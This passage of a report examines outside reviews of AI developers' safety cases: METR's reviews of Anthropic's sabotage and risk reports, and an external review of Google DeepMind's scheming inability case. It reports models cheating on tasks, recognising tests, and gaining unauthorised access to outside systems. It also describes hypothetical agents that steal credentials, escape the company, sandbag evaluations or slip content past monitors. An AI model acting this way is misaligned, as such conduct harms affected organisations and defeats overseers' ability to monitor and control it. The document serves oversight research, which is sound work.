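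The most interesting one concerned the second claim. Anthropic thought that to hide a bad motive, a model would have to work out a strategy without writing anything down, which Opus 4 seemed too weak to do. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive may not take a strategy, because it could be a habit instilled by training, which METR called "instinctual". In the first section's terms, this is an undercutting defeater. Opus 4 may well be unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but that doesn't show it can't hide a motive if doing so is simple.

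The second significant issue followed from the first. If Opus 4 could recognise a test (which researchers call evaluation awareness) without reasoning about it in words, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of an act of sabotage, mainly for attacks on safety research and training data.

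METR accepted the conclusion anyway because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had caused little trouble. It called the risk "very low" in its detailed assessment but "low" in its summary. Anthropic later used the two terms for different ratings.

METR made several requests of Anthropic for it to meet before future reports. Anthropic should put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, share them with reviewers, and develop tests that can establish an upper bound on what models can do in tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. It should also check its monitors against models deliberately trained to misbehave, test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, and predict a new model's performance in advance. None of these requests was a condition, because Anthropic had already deployed both models and METR had no authority over them.

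### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it committed to further sabotage reports because it expected later models to come close to one of its thresholds for autonomous AI research. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. METR began its official review the same day.

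METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But in announcing the review, METR (2026) said that several subclaims were weak, and that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability emerging.

One of METR's two main objections was to the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations Anthropic uses to look for bad intentions in a model. Much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as artificial. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. METR marked its view of this claim "uncertain", but at least mostly accepted every other claim in the review.

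METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own tests of how long a task the model can complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not tested or checked the two models in quite the same way. Cheating on these tests is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but an assessment that missed it could also have missed worse behaviour.

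The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, which might have pressured them.

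Some of the information Anthropic shared privately with METR revealed methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was therefore probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR's requests were more specific than in 2025:

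- train a model to hide misaligned reasoning, to find out how well it can;
- measure evaluation awareness and its effect on behaviour;
- replace the staff survey with stricter tests of dangerous capabilities;
- set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve the model, so that it can't simply learn to pass them;
- extend monitoring from a small part of internal coding work to nearly all of it, and have people try to defeat the monitoring.

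Anthropic acted quickly on the last point. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing its monitoring and found weaknesses, but concluded that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic said that, by August, every action on its most-used internal platform for AI agents passed through a monitor before execution. This looks like most of what METR had asked for, but the coverage figure comes from Anthropic itself.

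### May 2026: automated research

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covered several dangers, and METR reviewed the section on automated research and development. The worry is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, or of advancing other dangerous fields, and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to manage the consequences. Anthropic argued, in outline:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
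2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research works as an early proxy for the automation of other fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating any field is therefore very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disputed the evidence for the first step, which came mainly from the same survey of 16 people. The lowest estimate an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered both a 40% chance and a 0.1% chance, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

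The sample was also small. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff and all gave the same answer, that result would be compatible, at the usual 5% threshold, with about 17% of the whole staff disagreeing (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Employees read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a risk level in or out, and were asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". After running experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge the effect on their own work.

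METR thought the third step was probably right, but thought Anthropic should argue for it. It also found a gap between the second step and the conclusion. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could become dangerously fast without being fully automated.

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any key field.

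METR gave the same kind of verdict as the reviewer in the first section, who distrusted the detector but noticed a scrubber. METR's tests and the months of public use correspond to the scrubber, since they support the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but are not part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic would have neither kind of evidence if it used the same argument for a new and more capable model. METR expressly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which is newer and more capable, from its verdict.

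METR's grading scale obscures how serious this is. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion, so a very poor argument for a true conclusion can pass with no critical issues, as this one did. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic can make a sound argument would do better to read the text than to rely on the absence of critical issues.

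METR wanted future surveys to use a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also asked Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

### New text, new evidence and promises

METR published two versions each of its March and May reviews. In each pair, the original assesses the report as METR first received it, and the update accounts for Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends reading the originals. The pairs and their lists of removed issues are the closest these reviews come to recording which issues were closed, and METR decided which issues to remove.

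In March, METR removed two of eight significant issues after Anthropic revised its report. Both were about how Anthropic had built its argument. Anthropic had assumed that misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), although METR thought other stages of training could cause it too. Anthropic had also been vague about which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR also removed six minor issues, including two about claims Anthropic had made without giving its reasons.

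Anthropic settled other points with new evidence, which it mostly shared in private. METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 now refused fewer tasks related to safety research, and dropped the matter when Anthropic explained. METR had also worried that Anthropic's training exercises might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the exercises for this but told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more about the results, including those of further scans, and explained that people had done a basic check of the exercises the scan had missed. The public can see that METR reduced or dropped such concerns but mostly can't see why. In one case, Anthropic added the missing information to its revised report, and METR removed the issue.

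Most of the six significant issues that remained after the revision, including those on evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning, needed experiments to resolve, but one needed only an added sentence. The 2025 report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out of the 2026 report, evidently without anyone having resolved it. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and METR's list of issues removed after the revision does not include it.

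The two issues METR removed in May were both about wording. First, Anthropic had written that none of the 16 survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five whose first answers suggested otherwise had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated Anthropic's account in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers, and found the error only when it re-examined the survey for the later review. Second, Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in tools that the survey asked about.

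METR removed both caveats because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and it promised another update if the published changes affected its opinion. This is reasonable for a missing word, but the updated review therefore records two caveats as closed based on a promise. METR (2026) also contains a copy of the announcement that omits the statement about the expected changes. Rewording the survey results could not fix the four significant issues left in the updated review.

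### The August report and the incidents nobody had found

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called "Model 2". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", and that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement in May did not cover them.

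METR raised doubts about evaluation awareness in October 2025 and again in March, and by August Anthropic had publicly listed it among its own limitations. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include a heading on the possibility that it "may be more prevalent than we believe". *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its methods for measuring the problem were imperfect. This is progress, but a developer can't show that the problem is small enough to accept without measuring it well.

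Another of METR's requests from 2025 had become more important. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while assembling material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

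When METR was reassured in March by the absence of major incidents with Opus 4.6, nobody had yet noticed this one. It does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use of the finished model. But an absence of known incidents is reassuring only if people have looked for them carefully, and METR had asked for a better search five months earlier. The RAF made a worse version of this mistake when it was reassured by the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. The discovery also suggests that outside review can help before the reviewer reads anything, because the developer has to gather the evidence.

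### Two reviews in autumn 2026

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the reviewers as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

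The review of automated research, published on 5 November, was much more thorough and came closer to a real disagreement. Anthropic had updated its threshold since February. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the new threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The change addresses METR's complaint in May that danger could arrive before full automation. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold.

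METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR based this partly on differences between Anthropic's public and private reports. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording is accurate for that indicator, but it gives readers the impression that the figure is comfortably below two.

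METR had also been measuring the acceleration directly. It estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

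These numbers can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 2, because that also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. METR's staff did not fully agree. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings and Anthropic's policy as indicating that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

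The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to identify which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too, increasing the danger that worried METR.

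This is a serious argument, but Anthropic would also have had commercial reasons to redact the same material, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. In 2025 METR was able to assess the redactions and report that hardly any affected its conclusions. A year later METR had seen far more, and readers had to rely much more on its judgement.

By the end of 2026, METR's main caveats stood roughly as follows:

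| Caveat | First raised | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have pushed models to hide their reasoning | October 2025 | Anthropic investigated and revised its report |
| Models may recognise tests | October 2025 | Raised again in March 2026, then listed by Anthropic as a limitation |
| Anthropic should search harder for incidents | October 2025 | Wider searches in 2026, after real incidents |
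| Little evidence for an upper limit on capabilities | March 2026 | Raised again in May, and the best task-based tests had stopped being informative by August |
| The argument depends on other developers not using Claude at scale | March 2026 | Still missing after the March revision |
| Research could become dangerously fast before full automation | May 2026 | Anthropic adopted a threshold for speed, which METR thinks it may have crossed |

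Readers have to assemble such a table from several documents. METR does not assign owners or due dates to the issues it lists. Unlike Britain's nuclear regulator, it also does not keep the same number for an issue from one review to the next.

Other outsiders have examined parts of the same argument. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed a figure that Anthropic's staff had reported for their own productivity. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up the work by about 1.55 times. METR also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but lists it among its tests of models, separately from its reviews of companies' risk assessments.

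### What Anthropic's policy promises

Anthropic writes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that it can change at any time. Version 3, from 2026, calls for a report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's plan to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, which Anthropic could do for years without having any particular report reviewed.

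Anthropic changed its rules on governance and review again before the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR's reviews therefore arose from its arrangement with the company. At CERN, by contrast, the governing council sought the outside opinion on the collider's safety.

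### A reviewer that the developer can replace

Anthropic decides which reviewers to invite, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. It also decides which sections they review and what they see, and in March, May and October 2026 it could have stopped publication.

The reviews are some evidence against this. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and in November it reported that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. A veto would also have been hard to conceal in March and May, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. But the public can't know what METR would have found in sections it did not review, or what a harsher reviewer would have written.

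METR said in March that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control over what it published to redactions, and by November it had achieved this. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors and let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* covers the announcement). These changes made METR more independent, but Anthropic granted them and no law stops it from reversing them.

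### Reviews that come after release

METR published all these reviews after the models they covered were already in use, at least inside Anthropic. Its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out on 12 March, a month after the report. Its November review assessed the models as of a date 113 days earlier. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, as METR estimated, those 113 days brought as much progress as about 226 days would have before.

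METR's reviews came too late to inform the decision to release a model, though they did improve the next report. In March and May, METR's verdict relied in part on experience from after the release, so METR could not have reached the same verdict for the same reasons before Opus 4.6 went on sale. A reviewer with the powers of Britain's nuclear regulator would have had to find other evidence or withhold consent. Relying on evidence from after release to judge whether a model is safe is tolerable only while the worst harm the model could do is limited.

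### Agreement while the risk is low

METR has never disagreed with Anthropic's bottom line, but that record is weak evidence of how well either of them judges risk. If a model is plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, careful and careless reviewers will both agree that the risk is low. Suppose 19 of a company's first 20 models are safe. A reviewer who endorses all 20 without reading anything will be right 95% of the time but will miss the unsafe model.

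The caveats are better evidence of METR's care, because a careless reviewer would not have noticed the missing answer in a survey of 16 people. They don't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high. It came closest to that situation in the May review, where it said that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. That outside evidence does not exist for a new model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

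## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment of a safety case for Google DeepMind's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not endorse the case. They had little more than a public paper to work from, whereas METR had seen unpublished evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

### Two abilities a schemer would need

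Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way when used inside the company, in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
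2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is a model's ability to act against its overseers' wishes without their noticing. Google DeepMind divided situational awareness into three parts: knowing how companies train, deploy and oversee language models; using that knowledge to pursue an aim in the present situation; and seeking new information about that situation. To disable a monitor, for example, a model would have to know that such monitors exist, find out where the monitor runs, and work out how to use that information.

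This is called an inability argument because it is meant to show that the model is too weak to do the harm. It allows that the model may have bad intentions, which would be much harder to rule out. The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

### Six people and a public paper

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in all. The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Together they had expertise in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case.

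Google DeepMind did not pick the reviewers. Phuong clarified the top claim for them before they started, and the company could comment on a late draft. The published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers also did not state who funded their work, so readers can judge their organisational independence better than their financial independence.

They had a different kind of interest, because Robin Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, and the project aimed partly to find out whether outside review is worthwhile. The team concluded that it is, but that conclusion deserves more caution than their criticisms of the safety case, which anyone can check against the public paper.

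Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and examining safety cases that aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down initial doubts, so that members would not influence one another. The team then examined the scope, the system, the ways it could cause harm, the logic and the evidence before writing arguments against the case. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

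The reviewers' first lists of doubts, at least when combined, already included many of the problems they later described in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of these problems. A few experienced readers could therefore probably find most of the serious problems in much less than four person-months. The reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

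### What the case covers

The reviewers started with the top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram of the argument, which is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had aims its developer did not intend. The claim covers every kind of severe harm from such a model, but the text is mostly about harm through scheming.

Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case. In another 2025 paper, its researchers described it as harm significant to humanity as a whole and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they drew on a New York law and a British security agency's scale and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

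It was also unclear who would use the model. "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software on billions of devices. The reviewers considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it. They concluded that the case needed very strong evidence.

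Next they drew up their own model of the system, because Google DeepMind had not supplied one. It has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and check results, the software that writes prompts and stores memories, the tools the model can use, and the monitors. Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself. The others could supply some of what the model lacks. For instance, a prompt might describe the monitoring, and a series of harmless-looking actions might together cause harm without setting off an alarm.

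The reviewers also developed their own scenarios in which an AI could cause severe harm. In one, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in an environment that mistakenly has a privileged account and an open internet connection. The agent steals credentials and sets itself up outside the company. The reviewers thought stealth and situational awareness would help the agent do this but would not be necessary.

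The mistake at the start of this scenario is evidently realistic, since the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began with a similar one. The claim in Google DeepMind's diagram has to cover the scenario, although a case limited to scheming would not.

### Accidents as counter-examples

Google DeepMind argued that if human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

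They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

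The Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not count. CrowdStrike does, and it disproves the premise as worded. But if severe harm means significant harm to humanity, as Google DeepMind had suggested elsewhere, even CrowdStrike may not qualify. Both incidents show that one change can do enormous damage, and a saboteur could presumably disguise such a change as a mistake. But both were accidents, so they are not evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would get past the checks.

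A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, seems closer. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised bets that lost it billions of euros. He acted covertly under ordinary oversight, although one would still have to show that his stealth was not exceptional.

### Either ability or both

Two team members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. They objected to the "at least one" in the second step, because a model with only one of the abilities might still be dangerous. A stealthy model without situational awareness could find the information it needs in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly if staff approved of its actions. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities.

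The difference can be large. Suppose the tests give 90% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two results are independent. Confidence that the model is safe is then 99% (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) if lacking either ability is enough, but 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if it must lack both.

However, the results are unlikely to be independent, because a model that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on tests, could mislead the testers about both abilities.

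### What the tests show

The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. By this measure, the same result can support one claim much better than another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time and a model with stealth fails it 20% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure that a model lacks stealth should be about 83% sure after it fails.

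Now suppose the claim is about the model in actual use, where tools and memory could make it stealthier. A model that is stealthy with this help might still fail the test 70% of the time without it, so a failure raises confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 58%.

The reviewers did not publish numbers like these, because they considered them too subjective and the tests overlapped. They used a five-point scale in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

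| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Two stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. One required the model to take a forbidden opportunity and then hide what it had done, and the other required it to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini did badly on both. A third test required a long secret strategy, but a model could fail it just by being bad at planning. In a fourth, models tried to influence people's decisions and succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This is worrying, though it may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

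Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model could work out that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model that worked this out but chose not to change the file would get the same score as one that had not worked it out.

The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at each test from several angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. For anyone planning a review, the table is probably less important than finding that nine of the tests were nearly the same.

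### Counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will occur. The reviewers wrote three, each aimed at something the safety case depends on:

- **Tests.** Google DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, used a narrow set of tests, and inferred what the model could not do from what it did in a few tasks.
- **Oversight.** AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review. Google DeepMind did not specify who would check the model's work or who could stop it.
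- **The organisation.** Tests of a model reveal nothing about how the company controls later updates, protects its testing software from the model, or resists pressure to weaken its safeguards.

The counter-case on tests contains six separate arguments, and the reviewers considered any one of them sufficient if it was strong. One is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing a system from outside. To be 95% confident that a system meets that rate, testers would need about three billion consecutive trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

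No current AI company could meet that standard with tests of this kind. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust any safety case that depends on such tests, but decision-makers can't use it to tell a careful safety case from a careless one. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field. Their more specific complaints, such as the one about the nine similar tests, are more useful to developers, who can act on them.

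### Doubts without a risk assessment

The reviewers listed about 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already noted roughly half of them, including sandbagging, the speed at which AI can act, and the small number of people whose scores it had compared with the model's. It called these defeaters important but expected its conclusion to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the risk from any of them or explain why that risk was acceptable.

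The reviewers objected that residual risks "cannot be accepted" while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, because it would forbid residual doubts like the water company's about power cuts. The reviewers' own recommendation allows such doubts, provided that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk.

By that standard, the criticism of Google DeepMind is fair. Google DeepMind might have been able to accept the doubt about human scores if Gemini had done far worse than people on every stealth test, but Gemini did better than people on two of the five. The risk from an AI's speed is harder to assess because it depends on which systems the model could reach and how quickly staff could cut it off, and Google DeepMind had specified neither.

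### Research or release?

The reviewers could not tell what Google DeepMind's paper was for. When they each wrote down possible purposes, they came up with more than a dozen, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation. This uncertainty would weaken any reply from Google DeepMind that the paper was research and that the reviewers judged it by the wrong standard.

The evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind cites the safety case in the model card, its public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports there that an experimental version stayed below its alert threshold. But in its later safety framework, the company describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision.

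If the paper was only research, it is unreasonable to fault it for lacking a hazard log or a numerical risk target. The missing examples and the narrow tests would still be weaknesses, because they affect whether the conclusion follows. And once a company cites an argument in a model card, readers will reasonably take it as support for releasing the model. Google DeepMind could have prevented the confusion with a sentence about what the argument was for.

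In either case, the review came too late for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had limited its conclusion to the model and immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared eleven months after the paper. The conclusion was always likely to expire quickly, because developers want their models to plan well and understand their surroundings, and these abilities also make scheming easier.

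### A register for a robot company

The reviewers' list of defeaters has some features of an issue register. Each label shows which claim the defeater attacks, so D1.1.1.2-1 is the first defeater against claim C1.1.1.2, and many entries suggest a remedy. But the entries have no owners or due points, and the reviewers had no authority to make Google DeepMind respond.

In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, and asked whether it could safely let a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 write its software. They hoped to use Google DeepMind's safety case as one part of RobotCorp's.

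The safety case did not fit RobotCorp's needs. The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp would not tolerate a loss above $10 million or a single death. Google DeepMind had also relied on its own internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The case was therefore arguably a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent harm, rather than a pure inability argument.

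RobotCorp's case adds physical limits on the robots and strict checks on the agent's code. Its register lists 18 defeaters, each with the claim it attacks, a status, and a "severity" that mostly reflects its importance to the argument. Three entries show how this works:

| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that oversight designed for people works as well on AI | Superseded by new checks on code | Low for the case as a whole |
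| A model could recognise a test and change its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument, irrelevant to the controls |
| Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High, and more evidence cannot solve it |

For the first entry, the team withdrew the assumption that oversight works equally well on AI but kept it in the file as a record. Under the new checks, every change has to pass several tools on systems the agent cannot alter, and other software looks for harmful combinations of changes that seem innocent separately, so a reviewer doesn't have to outsmart the agent. This is a sensible response, but RobotCorp has no evidence yet that the checks work. The "Low" rating is therefore the severity expected if the plan succeeds.

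The second entry shows why a rating has to refer to a particular argument. If a model behaved well only during tests, the claim that it is unable to scheme would fail, but a tool that inspects every line of code the model writes would be much less affected.

The third could never be closed under the reviewers' strict April rule, because no evidence or better argument would resolve it. RobotCorp could restrict how employees use the agent and watch for changes, but somebody would eventually have to accept the remaining risk or refuse to deploy the agent. The team instead changed the decision so that the imaginary managers now decide only whether to pay for more work on the controls, and deployment has to wait.

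This register is better than a plain list, but its labels need definitions. A reader has to guess how "open, acknowledged" differs from "acknowledged, unresolved". It also doesn't list who owns each entry, when it is due or who may close it, and a real company would need all three.

### Which doubt to investigate first

In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues suggested ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be correct, how much work it would take to find out, and how much they would affect the case. They advised starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be correct and those that take the least work to investigate, though these two rules can conflict.

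Suppose one defeater has a 60% chance of proving correct and takes ten days to investigate, while another has a 30% chance and takes two days. The team will stop and redesign the system as soon as either proves correct. Starting with the likelier one takes an average of 10 + (0.4 × 2) = 10.8 days of work, compared with 2 + (0.7 × 10) = 9 days for starting with the quicker one. When the defeaters are independent, the team should start with the one that has the highest probability of proving correct per day of work.

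The probabilities are hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to play experts in different fields. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. They assessed eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks, putting the probability that models might scheme at 19% and the other seven between 62% and 73%. Those seven estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points between runs, so the small differences among them are little help in ranking the defeaters. The copies also share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

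A team should also check whether it still needs the part of the argument that a defeater attacks. Eleven of the 18 entries in RobotCorp's register concern the inability argument, which Barrett and colleagues planned to remove from the next version. They could then drop all eleven without investigating them.

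## Laws and proposals for standing review of frontier AI

Neither METR nor the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case had a legal right to see evidence or the power to delay a model. In 2026, two American states passed laws on independent review, members of Congress proposed a national system, and leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but warns that tests of AI systems often fail to measure what assessors want to measure.

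### Compliance and adequacy

An AI company's safety framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it requires. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether following it would keep the risk acceptably low. An adequacy review is therefore much closer to reviewing a safety case.

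Suppose the water company's rules require a monthly test of its chlorine detector. A compliance auditor finds twelve test records for the year and passes the company, even though every test took place in a warm room. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the detector also works in the cold. But a reviewer who reads only the safety case could approve an excellent testing programme that nobody carries out, so each kind of review can miss problems that the other finds.

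Compliance audits are easier because the auditor doesn't have to judge how dangerous a model is. They also favour companies with vague rules, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" outside advice.

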